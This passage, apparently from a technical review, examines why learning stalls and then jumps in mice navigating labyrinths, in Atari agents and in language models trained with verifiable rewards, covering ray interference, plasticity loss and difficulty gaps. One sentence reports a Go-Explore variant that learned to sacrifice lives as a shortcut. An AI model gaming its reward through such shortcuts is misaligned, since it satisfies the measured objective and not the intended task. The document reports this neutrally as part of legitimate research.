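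Changing the order of updates can test whether the delay between the first success and the jump comes from value spreading slowly backward through earlier states. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) stores an episode and updates its states from last to first, so value can travel the whole path in one pass. If this removes most of the delay, slow backward spread was probably the cause. If the delay remains, it had another cause.

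### Mice in a labyrinth

Some of the best data on the timing of first reward, exploration and sudden improvement come from mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let mice move freely between a cage and a dark maze for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice had water in the cage and none in the maze.

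All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. Their first routes there from the entrance sometimes took hundreds of moves, though the shortest route takes six. After about ten rewards, they could navigate there efficiently, and late in the night about 75% of their routes were perfect. When the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, three of four mice still went to the correct port before visiting the place where a scent trail would have led, so the mice were not simply following a trail.

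The average across animals improved smoothly, but several mice improved in steps. One mouse, C1, found the water after 75 seconds in the maze. Its rate of rewards stayed low until 1,380 seconds and then rose fivefold. At 2,070 seconds, it also began taking long direct routes to the water, through more than six junctions, five times as often. Until then, it had taken such routes no more often than similar routes to dead ends without water. Rosenberg and colleagues found sudden changes in at least five of the ten mice and could date them to within about 200 seconds. The others improved more gradually.

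C1 is a clear counterexample to a simple first-reward account, because its first jump came more than 20 minutes after its first drink. An account based on how much of the maze it had covered does not fit well either. At the average pace of about 2,000 decisions an hour, C1 would have made about 770 decisions by the first jump, and it needed only 76 visits to dead ends to see half of the dead ends in the maze. It had probably seen most of the maze well before its behaviour changed.

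The mice also kept exploring rather than switching to exploiting. The thirsty ones spent 92% of their maze time exploring early in the night and still spent 75% late in the night, when they could run straight to the water. After a drink, they went back to exploring about 90% of the time. Mice with no water in the maze explored just as efficiently. The routes to water changed abruptly while exploration continued, so a jump does not require a fall in exploration.

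The measurements could exaggerate the jumps. A long direct route requires the right choice at seven or more junctions in a row, so a single wrong choice means the route isn't counted. If the choices are independent, direct routes through seven junctions become five times as frequent when accuracy per junction rises only from 60% to about 76%. Rosenberg and colleagues also dated the changes by fitting step functions, which produces a step even if the change was gradual. But they got much the same result when they required even longer routes, and the change was still fast if accuracy rose that much within a few minutes.

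The port gave at most one drop every 90 seconds, so a mouse that already drank nearly that often could not raise its reward rate by navigating better. This may be why C1's reward rate did not change at the second jump.

### Gradual values or a map of the maze

Backward spread could explain why C1 learned to reach the water from distant parts of the maze later than it learned to collect water regularly. Later recordings show something similar in animals. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (Krausz, Comrie and colleagues, 2023) measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, in ten rats as they ran between three reward ports. When a rat received one reward after a series of unrewarded runs along the same path, dopamine rose near the port on the next run. Over later runs, the rise moved further back along the path. *A gradual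 temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) found that dopamine responses in mice moved gradually from the reward to the cue that predicted it.

But a reward at a port made the rats more likely to choose that port again even if they had last reached it by a different route, which backward spread along one path can't explain. Krausz and colleagues conclude that the brain combines gradual spread along the path taken with inference from knowledge of the maze.

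Rosenberg and colleagues' mice also had knowledge that did not come from repeated reward. On their first trip into the maze, most went as far as a dead end and then ran straight home, often by a different route from the one they took in. The run home takes six correct choices among three options each, which a random walker would manage about once in 729 tries. *Endotaxis* proposes that connections between map cells in the brain strengthen as an animal moves between neighbouring places. Finding water then marks a location on this map, and the animal can navigate there from anywhere the map covers. Under this model, the jump requires both exploration and a first reward, and should follow whichever comes later.

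Two recent experiments support the idea that mice learn a maze's layout separately from its rewards. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, trained mice to run to whichever of 36 towers was lit, with random starting points and goals. After experience with earlier layouts, the mice chose well above chance on the first day in a new one, even where the shortest path led away from the goal. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, concluded from computer models that much of the learning in another labyrinth happens before the first reward. Mice that lacked both the neocortex and hippocampus could still learn the task, but they improved later because they explored inefficiently. This is good evidence that exploration can determine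 when an improvement begins.

But seeing a new layout does not always change the policy. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, mice learned to run around an obstacle to reach a shelter. The researchers then removed the obstacle. After a brief chance to explore, the mice often still took the old detour. A simulated agent that immediately updated its map and replanned took the direct route 94% of the time. Agents that updated gradually behaved more like the mice.

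A direct test would be to let mice explore the labyrinth for several hours before adding the water port. If most of the delay comes from learning the map, they should navigate well after very few drinks. If it comes from value spreading back from the water, they should need about as many drinks as mice that are new to the maze. Edward Tolman and colleagues used a similar design in their studies of latent learning, which Pereira and colleagues describe.

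### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, the standard test of exploration in deep reinforcement learning was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an early deep agent that used ε-greedy exploration, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

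Because the score could not show progress during such a flat stretch, researchers also counted how many of the 24 rooms in the first level an agent had visited. Agents with a novelty bonus reached more rooms than DQN. The room count can therefore show whether exploration is improving before the score does, although an agent that enters a room has not necessarily learned what to do there.

*Go-Explore* (2019) separated exploration from learning a reliable policy. Its first phase stores places the agent has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Its second phase trains a policy to reproduce the best routes under less predictable conditions. On the resetting lock, a program that can restore the furthest position directly needs two tries per position on average, so twenty positions take 40 choices instead of 2.1 million. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points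 without knowledge specific to the game and 666,474 with it.

*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version passed the human record of 1.2 million, so the game was no longer an example of a task that learning agents cannot handle. The paper also describes a plateau in one version of the agent, which had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut and often arrived in the treasure room on its last life. A bug in the Atari software then prevented it from reaching the next level. Better coverage or another reward would not have removed that limit, so the researchers ended each training episode at the first death.

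These results show that the method of exploration can determine whether an agent ever scores. They are weaker evidence about jumps, because final scores and averages do not show how quickly individual agents improved after finding the key.

### Does the jump follow first reward or coverage?

To find out whether the jump follows the first reward or broad coverage of the state space, a researcher would record when the agent first receives reward in each run, when it has visited most of the relevant states, and when the jump starts. If the jump follows the first reward, the gap between the two should stay short even when the first reward comes much later in some runs than in others. The same comparison works for coverage. The first reward and broad coverage may occur at nearly the same time, so it also helps to change one without the other, for example by starting some agents next to the goal.

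DELTA's HAS puzzles do not fit the simple explanation that a plateau lasts until the model finds its first reward. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would probably have produced a full pass long before the jump, so slow learning from rare successes explains the delay better.

Wider exploration can also leave performance unchanged. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) trained a language model to choose more evenly among its likely next tokens. The variety of its choices rose slowly and then jumped, which the paper attributes to previously unlikely lines of reasoning appearing in its samples. Although the policy had started to visit new states, its accuracy on two standard tests stayed about the same.

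Huang and colleagues proved that, for tasks of increasing length, a plateau can end in a rapid rise in performance once the reward for the next length becomes detectable. During the plateau, training on shorter tasks keeps improving features that the longer tasks need. The timing of the jump therefore depends on how much those features have improved as well as on exploration.

The gridworld mouse is even harder for all three versions to explain. It sometimes reaches the cheese during its plateaus, so it is not waiting for a first reward. Elliott and colleagues found that the mouse's intermediate policies depend on how often the cheese appears in the top-left corner. When the cheese is no more likely to appear there than in any other cell, the mouse never learns the policies that favour the corner, and the plateaus those policies cause do not occur.

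## Competition between skills in one network

The gridworld mouse reached a plateau after learning to head for the corner where the cheese usually was. Learning one skill early can delay learning others that depend on the same parameters, because an update that improves one skill can make another worse. Schaul and colleagues worked out how this produces plateaus in a task with two skills. They named the effect *ray interference*, after a plot of learning paths that looks a little like the fish. Their mathematics is exact for that task. In 2019 they conjectured that the same thing happens in large networks, and later experiments support some parts of the conjecture better than others.

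### Two lights and two buttons

In a simple example, an agent sees a red or green light and then presses button A or B. It earns 1 for pressing A when the light is red or B when it is green, and nothing otherwise. J₁ is the probability that it presses A when the light is red, and J₂ is the probability that it presses B when the light is green. The total return is J₁ + J₂.

The policy has three parameters:

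J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃),  J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ₁ matters only at a red light and θ₂ only at a green one. θ₃ is a shared bias toward button A, whatever the light. Raising it helps the red skill and harms the green one. The gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) · (1, 0, 1)
∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between these gradients. A small update for one skill helps the other if the cosine is positive, harms it if the cosine is negative, and doesn't affect it if the cosine is 0. Here the cosine is −1/2 for all parameter values.

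If the agent trains on both lights equally with REINFORCE, and the steps are very small, the two skills change at these rates:

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)
dJ₂/dt = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

The positive term is a skill's gain from its own successes, and the negative term is its loss from training on the other light, which pushes the shared bias the wrong way. When J₁ is small, the gain shrinks with the square of J₁ but the loss shrinks only in proportion to J₁, so a weak skill can lose more than it gains.

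Suppose the agent is right 5% of the time at a red light and 50% of the time at a green one. The red skill gains 0.0045 per unit of time and loses 0.0119, so it worsens at a rate of about 0.007. The green skill gains 0.125 and loses the same 0.0119, so it improves at about 0.11. Solving the equations numerically from this point gives the following path:

| Time | Red skill | Green skill | Total return |
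|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2.4% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 17 | 2.1% | 96% | 0.98 |
| 31 | 2.5% | 97% | 1.00 |
| 47 | 5.0% | 98% | 1.03 |

The red skill is back at its starting level after 47 units of time and passes 50% a little after time 60, so the total return rises, plateaus for a long time and rises again. Without the shared bias, each skill would follow the one-skill equation for rare success, and the red skill would reach 50% at about time 25.

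### Winner-take-all regions and flat plateaus

A *winner-take-all region* is a set of policies from which one skill improves while every other skill stalls or gets worse. In this task, the red skill declines whenever J₂(1 − J₂) is more than twice J₁(1 − J₁). If the green skill succeeds 50% of the time, the red skill declines when its own success rate is below about 15%. When both success rates are close to zero, the red skill declines if the green skill's rate is more than twice its own. If all directions from the origin of the plot are equally likely, about 59% of starting points near zero lie in a winner-take-all region for one skill or the other.

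The weaker skill stops declining only when the stronger skill is almost perfect and its gradient has nearly vanished. By then the weaker skill is worse than it was at the start, and it has to recover slowly, because learning is slow when success is rare.

Learning stops at four points. At (0, 0) neither skill succeeds, but even a slight chance of success moves the policy away. At (1, 1) both skills are perfect, and nearby policies move toward this point. The other two, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are *saddle points*, where the agent has mastered one skill and never succeeds at the other. A saddle point attracts a policy from some directions and repels it in others. A typical path approaches one as the stronger skill improves, slows almost to a stop, and leaves as the weaker skill starts to improve.

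On the paths that have a plateau, the curve starts to speed up again where J₁ + J₂ = 1. The rate of improvement there, which Schaul and colleagues call the plateau's flatness, is

2J₁²(1 − J₁)²

A lower rate means a flatter plateau. If the weaker skill is at 5% when the path reaches this line, the rate is 0.0045. At 1% it is 0.0002, and at about 0.2% it is 0.00001. In the calculations, a path with a plateau rate of about 0.0001 took ten times as long as one with no plateau.

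The balance between the skills matters as much as their level. If both start at 10%, they improve together without a plateau. Among starting points with a total return of 0.2 but different balances between the skills, about half led to a plateau flat enough to cause at least a tenfold delay.

### Removing interference or coupling

This account requires both interference between skills and coupling between performance and learning speed. Schaul and colleagues tested each condition by removing it. When they kept both and trained on sampled actions, 20% of runs crossed a plateau with a flatness of 0.00001 or less. The effect disappeared when they eliminated interference, either by training a separate network for each skill or by using a table with separate entries for each light. It also disappeared when they eliminated coupling, either by choosing actions uniformly at random during training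 or by using supervised training.

Supervised training is the more surprising case, because the cosine between the two gradients is still −1/2, but it weights the skills differently. With the red skill at 5% and the green one at 50%, supervised updates improve the red skill at a rate of about 0.067 and the green one at 0.013. The weaker skill now improves faster, and any temporary loss falls on a skill that is already strong.

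A similar argument applies to other tasks. Suppose the gradient of each skill is a direction multiplied by a factor f(J) that depends on J, the agent's performance at that skill. If f(0) = 0, an agent that never succeeds at a skill learns nothing about it, and saddle points and plateaus follow under mild assumptions. As with a single skill, f(J) is J(1 − J) for REINFORCE and 1 − J for supervised learning. Mixing 10% random actions into the training data is enough to keep f(0) above zero.

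Plateaus multiply as the number of skills grows. In runs with eight skills that all interfered with one another, the agent typically learned about three before the first plateau and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Interference has suppressed the last skill for the longest time, so it starts from the lowest level. It also has to improve without disturbing the seven skills already learned, and whenever it disturbs them, their updates pull the parameters back.

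Making the network deeper or wider did not change the pattern much. For the same starting performance, adding buttons that were wrong for every light made the problem easier, because learning to avoid them helped all the skills at once.

### Plateaus without reinforcement learning

Supervised networks can also learn in steps. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies *deep linear networks*, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer could, but it learns very differently because its layers are multiplied together.

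The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong mode and the difference between two kinds of finch a weak one. If u is how much of a mode the network has learned, then under suitable starting conditions

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

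where τ is set by the learning rate. Each mode follows an S-curve, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at u = 0.000001. The network has half-learned the strong mode after 1.9τ and the weak one after 6.9τ. The strong mode is more than 90% complete by 2.2τ and the weak one does not reach 10% until 5.8τ, so the error has a plateau in between. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), notes that the same theory captures how children come to tell broad categories apart before finer ones.

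These curves look like those of the eight-skill agent, but the mechanism is different. In the exact solution, the modes do not affect one another and finish at different times because they have different strengths. From random starting parameters they do compete, and Saxe and colleagues measured the resulting delay. The wait also depends far less on the starting point than under a policy gradient, where halving a small success probability doubles the wait. Here, halving the initial u of the weak mode adds only about 0.35τ to a wait of 6.9τ.

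Schaul and colleagues note the resemblance but do not treat the two cases as the same. The resemblance complicates their own test, because their supervised learner, which had no plateaus, also had no hidden layers. A deep network may still have plateaus even without the coupling, so a staircase-shaped curve alone is weak evidence of ray interference.

### Restarting Atari agents where they stall

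Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for interference within single video games. Their main test case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Schaul and colleagues had suggested because its rooms call for different skills. The agent was Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, with an added novelty bonus. It quickly reached 6,600 points and stayed there for the rest of the 200-million-frame run.

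The researchers then created a second agent that began every episode from the position where the original had stalled. It had its own copy of the network, so its learning could not damage the original's play in the earlier rooms. They called it the Memento agent, after the film about a man who can't remember how he got where he is. The Memento agent reliably made progress and reached a maximum score of 14,500. Neither longer training nor a larger network got the original past 6,600.

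To repeat the test on the whole Atari suite, Fedus and colleagues needed an automatic way to find where the original agent got stuck. They took an episode from that agent's replay buffer and chose the earliest state at which the score reached its maximum.

| Change | Median improvement over the original agent |
|---|---|
| Memento restart, Rainbow | 25.0% |
| Memento restart, DQN | 17% |
| Rainbow trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
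| Rainbow with twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

The restart improved Rainbow's score in 75% of games. The figure for the larger network is uncertain, because a caption in the paper's appendix reports no median improvement. The Memento agent needed 5 million frames to match the gain that doubling the training time produced in 200 million.

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and checked how its prediction errors changed in the others. In *Pong*, where restarting did not help much, training on one segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. Interference was also strong in *Breakout*, where training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. These results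 are the paper's best evidence that parts of one game can compete for the same network.

### What else a restart changes

Besides having separate parameters, the Memento agent spent all its time beyond the sticking point, while the original had to play its way there in every episode. Fedus and colleagues argue that exploration was not the problem, since the original's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. This shows that the original agent got there, but not that it had enough such experience to learn from. Go-Explore also makes rapid progress by returning to the edge of what it has explored.

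The measured gain also depends on the starting state. The highest-scoring state in an episode may be one that the original agent reached only on a good run, which would inflate the new agent's gain. When Fedus and colleagues used a varied set of starting states, the median gain for Rainbow fell from 25.0% to 11.9%, although a larger share of games improved. They attribute the smaller gain to the greater difficulty of learning from many starting points. The choice of state can also lower the new agent's score, because some of the chosen states were positions it could not escape.

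A third possibility is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning. A fresh network would then do better even if the skills never competed. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a Memento agent that started with the original agent's weights also got past the plateau. Across the Atari suite, Rainbow did slightly better with the old weights than with random ones, and DQN did slightly worse. A network that could no longer learn should have stayed stuck no matter where its episodes began, so loss of plasticity probably doesn't explain most of the Rainbow result.

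It does seem to cause plateaus elsewhere. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test that gives a network fresh parameters without changing its behaviour at first. They froze its final layers, h, and added two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set, h′. One copy learns and the other stays fixed:

output = h(x) + h′₁(x) − h′₂(x)

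The two new terms cancel at the moment of the change, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same. If the agent then improves where an unchanged copy does not, the old layers were probably holding it back.

In the game *Phoenix*, the agent had stopped improving, and the injection doubled its final score. The injection made no difference in *Assault*, where the agent was stuck at around 2,800 points. At that score, the game begins to require an action that had been useless until then, so Nikishin and colleagues attribute the plateau to inadequate exploration. They describe loss of plasticity as their best interpretation of the successful cases but do not claim that the test proves it. Freezing the old layers and training new ones might also reduce interference between skills.

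Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss more directly. They trained saved copies of Atari agents to each match a new set of random targets. In most games, copies saved later in training did modestly worse than earlier ones. In games with rare rewards, some networks lost much of their ability to tell states apart. One agent in a version of *Pong* with sparser rewards started to improve only after its network had recovered this ability. Keeping some of the network's features close to their initial values improved scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* without any special exploration method.

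That result makes it harder to treat the game as a test of exploration alone or interference alone, as does *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In twenty repeated runs on the same game, agents with a novelty bonus earned more reward when the researchers also counteracted plasticity loss. Each new room shows the network images unlike those it has trained on, so an agent that explores well also depends more on its network's ability to keep learning.

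### How far the bandit result reaches

The Atari experiments support interference better than the full theory. Rainbow and DQN learn from replay buffers, which should weaken the coupling that ray interference requires, but replay did not remove it completely. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Rainbow trained almost entirely on the opening segment at first and later alternated between segments, partly because its buffer sampled experiences with large prediction errors more often.

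These agents also estimate values, whereas the two-light agent adjusts its policy directly. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in games with frequent rewards, value-based training produced networks in which an update for one state had little effect on others, almost as in a lookup table. Policy-gradient training produced networks in which such an update had a large effect. This suggests that ray interference is more of a risk for policy-gradient methods, including those that train language models.

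There is some evidence of it there. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked a fixed set of answers that each model had written before training. After a small update on one problem, the log-probability of an answer to another changes by approximately

learning rate × (dot product of the two answers' gradients) × (advantage of the trained answer)

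The dot product has the same role as the cosine in the two-light task, and the advantage is the reward compared with the average. As training continued, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers to other problems. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the starting model's. The model tended to improve on problems it was likely to answer correctly at the start and get worse on those it was unlikely to answer correctly.

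The drop in pass@256 is stronger evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems than the falling probability of old answers, which could just mean that it now writes its solutions differently. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a remedy that trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and penalises it for abandoning its earlier answers. On the Minerva test, a 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@256 of 66.9% before training, 60.7% after ordinary GRPO and 71.7% with the remedy. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same with both methods. Because the remedy changes two things, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing competition between problems. The declines also lasted to the end of training, so these runs show gains on some problems and losses on others, but not the late recovery that would end a plateau.

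*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original two-skill design by training a language model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. An easy problem on an unrelated topic greatly delayed progress on the hard one. A related easy problem did much less harm, and may even have helped slightly (the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent on this). The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, which suggests that the harm depends on how the solutions to the easy and hard problems interact in the network. This is only one demonstration, however, and larger mixtures of easy and hard problems raise further questions about difficulty.

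### Two control experiments

Schaul and colleagues propose two ways to check whether ray interference is causing a plateau. One is to reduce interference by changing the network, for example by giving each skill its own network or output layers. The other is to reduce coupling by training on a fixed set of data or on more experience from other policies. If the plateau shrinks, ray interference is a likely cause.

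Neither experiment is conclusive alone. Data from a better policy would shorten the wait for a rare success even if the agent had only one skill to learn, so reducing coupling can't distinguish ray interference from rare success as the cause of a plateau. Separate networks add capacity and fresh parameters, which might end a plateau caused by loss of plasticity. A fairer version trains one network per skill from the start, on the same fixed data, with as many parameters in total as the shared network.

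Plotting each skill separately also helps to tell these causes apart. If rare success is the only cause, a weak skill should improve very slowly. With ray interference, it should often get worse while another improves, as the red-light skill did when it fell from 5% to 2%. However, in the earlier example with three actions, the probability of the best action also fell at first, even though there was only one situation to learn. Giving each situation its own network would remove a plateau caused by interference between situations, but not the plateau in that example.

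These checks require a list of skills, and most tasks don't have one. Fedus and colleagues used the game score as a stand-in. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the competing skills in *Ms. Pac-Man* might be collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts, and eating ghosts, but they did not test this.

They also caution that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, even on complex tasks. Some agents that train on many tasks at once show no visible plateaus. This may be because learning one task helps with the others more than it interferes, or because techniques that engineers adopted for stability happen to reduce interference.

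## Gaps in difficulty and progress the reward does not show

Training on easy problems can also help with hard ones, if both need the same skill. The skill then keeps improving on the easy problems while the agent still fails every hard one, and success on the hard ones can come suddenly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, worked out the most detailed theory of this effect. (The revised version is *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker grades the final answer.)

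### Many steps, one reward

In an example task, a model is given a dial with d positions and a list of L instructions, each of which moves the dial in a known way. The model has to apply the instructions in order and write down the dial's position after each one. It gets a reward of 1 if the last position is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the earlier positions it wrote. Problems differ in difficulty only through their length, L.

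The model is a small transformer with one attention layer. At each step, the attention layer has to find the next instruction, and the rest of the network has to apply it to the current position. Huang and colleagues assume that the rest of the network can already apply any single instruction, and they freeze that part. Each instruction and each step of the solution has a label, and a fixed rule pairs the labels. The attention layer has to learn this rule from the reward alone.

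Two scores describe what the attention layer has learned: q for the right instruction and r for every wrong one.

attention on the right instruction = e^q / (e^q + (L − 1)e^r)

Both scores start at zero, so the right instruction initially gets a share of 1/L. During training r hardly changes, and almost all the progress is growth in q. Problems of every length use the same q, so practice on short problems helps with long ones instead of interfering with them.

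### The critical length

The frozen part of the network usually applies the right instruction despite some stray attention, as long as that instruction receives more than about 1/C of the total. Here C is a constant that reflects how strongly the frozen part responds to its inputs. At length L, an untrained attention layer gives the right instruction a 1/L share, so the untrained model stops being able to follow instructions at a length of roughly C.

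For lengths from 2 to C, Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE learns the task from the final reward alone. For lengths above 2C, they prove that the gradient is almost flat while the attention scores are still close to zero. Its size is at most about

(1 / L_max) · d^(−Ω(L))

where L_max is the greatest length and Ω(L) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to L. The gradient therefore shrinks exponentially as problems get longer. The two results leave the range between C and 2C open.

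In this flat region, a model that moves the dial at random still earns the reward about once in d attempts, but it learns almost nothing from these successes. The gradient depends on how much more often the right move appears in successful attempts than in attempts overall. If even one other move is completely random, every final position is equally likely whatever the model does at the current step, so the right move is no more common among the successes. Collecting more successes would therefore hardly help, unlike in the earlier two-action example, where learning was slow because successes were rare.

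Step-by-step supervision avoids this problem by giving each step its own learning signal. The trainer shows the model the right position after every instruction and asks only for the next position. Huang and colleagues prove that the same network then learns problems well beyond the critical length, so the obstacle is the final-answer reward, not the network's design.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, for a task in which success is common from the start. The model sees two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. An attempt stops when it reaches the end of either chain, so a model that wanders at random is right about half the time. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain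 point by point, and this carries over to longer distances. If the share of such examples vanishes, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training, so a high success rate does not guarantee a useful learning signal.

### Large and moderate gaps

Suppose the training data contain equal shares of problems of several lengths. The shortest has length C, and each of the others is R times as long as the one before. Huang and colleagues call a length *visible* once its expected return reaches 1%, and *mastered* once it reaches 99%. Let T_vis(k) and T_mas(k) be the times at which this happens for the k-th length, and let η be the size of each update. If R is large, then

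T_vis(k+1) − T_mas(k) = Θ̃(L_max / η) · d^(C−1)

T_mas(k+1) − T_vis(k+1) ≤ Õ(L_max / η) · L_(k+1)

The symbols Θ̃ and Õ leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The first line gives the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next. The second gives an upper bound on how long the rise then takes. Since d^(C−1) is far larger than any of the lengths, the return on each new length stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

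If R is a moderate constant of at least 2, the limit on the rise stays the same, but the wait becomes much shorter:

T_vis(k+1) − T_mas(k) ≤ Õ(L_max / η) · d^(RC/(R+C) − 1)

With d = 1,000, C = 4 and R = 2, the last factor is 10, compared with a billion for a large ratio. Huang and colleagues call this the *relay effect*, because performance at each length starts to improve while the previous length still provides a learning signal.

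The theorems do not give a threshold between moderate and large ratios for a particular model. "Large" means that R grows without limit as d grows, so a practitioner cannot use either theorem to determine whether a ratio of 5 is safe.

### What improves during the plateau

The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how success at each length depends on attention. It uses d = 1,000 and C = 4 and leaves out lucky guesses, which add at most about 0.1%. The first column is the ratio of the attention on the right instruction to the attention on each wrong one.

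| Attention ratio | Success, length 4 | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 40 | Steps per mistake, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 770 |
| 5 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 29,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 27 million |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 210 million |

Suppose the training data contain only problems of lengths 4 and 40. The model masters length 4 at a ratio of about 3, but its return on length 40 does not visibly rise until the ratio reaches about 19. In between, the return on both lengths is almost constant while attention keeps sharpening. At first, nearly all of this hidden progress comes from the short problems, because the long ones contribute almost no gradient.

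The short problems also become worse at driving that progress. Huang and colleagues show that the signal from length L is roughly proportional to

pᴸ(1 − p)

where p is approximately the probability of getting one step right. When p is small, almost no attempt gets every step right, so the first factor removes the signal. When p is close to 1, the second factor removes it, because few mistakes are left to correct. At a ratio of 10, the length-4 problems produce one mistake in 1.7 million steps, and attention sharpens extremely slowly. If the data also include length 16, those problems succeed 77% of the time at this point and give a signal about 20,000 times as strong. Intermediate problems shorten the plateau because they still contain mistakes that the model can learn from.

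This raises a practical difficulty because real training estimates gradients from samples, while the theory uses exact averages. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts without a failure, and at a success rate of 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one. The signal from an easy problem could therefore vanish in practice long before attention is sharp enough for the hard one. Some training programs also discard problems that the model always solves, which in this theory would remove the main source of progress during a plateau.

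### Testing the theory

Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on a dial with 96 positions, where each instruction moves it forward by some amount. They first taught the network single moves, then froze that part and trained the attention layer with REINFORCE. When every problem had the same length, the model learned length 5 almost perfectly but made little progress on lengths 15 and 45. The strongest attention weight nearly always fell on the right instruction for length 5, but how often it did so levelled off much lower for the longer problems.

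When trained on a mix of problems with lengths 5, 15 and 45, where each length is 3 times the previous one, the model eventually solved even the 45-step problems almost perfectly. When trained on lengths 5 and 35, a ratio of 7, it never made progress on the 35-step problems. That the model learned 45-step problems but not 35-step ones is good evidence that the gap between lengths matters as well as the difficulty of the hardest problem.

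The experiments support the long plateau better than the fast rise that should end it. The run with the large ratio stayed flat to the end. The clearest jumps came in the run with the ratio of 3, which is supposed to represent the smoother case, though its curves still had shorter plateaus. Huang and colleagues also plotted attention only for the runs with a single length, so readers cannot check the central claim about hidden progress, that attention kept sharpening in the mixed runs after the model had mastered the easy problems.

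The 96-position dial does not meet the assumptions of the proofs, which require a group (a set of moves that can be combined and undone) that cannot be broken down into simpler groups and in which the order of moves matters. On the dial, moving forward 10 and then 20 is the same as moving 20 and then 10, so a model could use every instruction in the wrong order and still earn the reward. Huang and colleagues consider this a mild problem at the lengths they tested. The theorems also cover only a single attention layer whose attention is spread evenly at the start, whereas a pretrained language model has many layers and already has strong attention patterns.

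Huang and colleagues tested the idea on such models by training Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B on multiplication problems, using mixtures with different gaps between digit counts. A larger gap again produced a prolonged plateau at the next digit count, and success on the largest numbers in the mixture stayed at zero throughout training. These runs show that the effect of the gap does not depend on a single attention layer or a frozen skill. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because multiplying larger numbers also requires more carrying and tracking more partial results.

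Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a broader limit that real problems can be hard because they require rare knowledge or involve an unfamiliar context, not just because they take more steps. The theory also leaves out planning and search.

### A search task with no initial success

An independent experiment does involve search. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a star-shaped network, with several branches leading out from a centre, and asked it to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded, and training on these problems alone left its success rate at zero.

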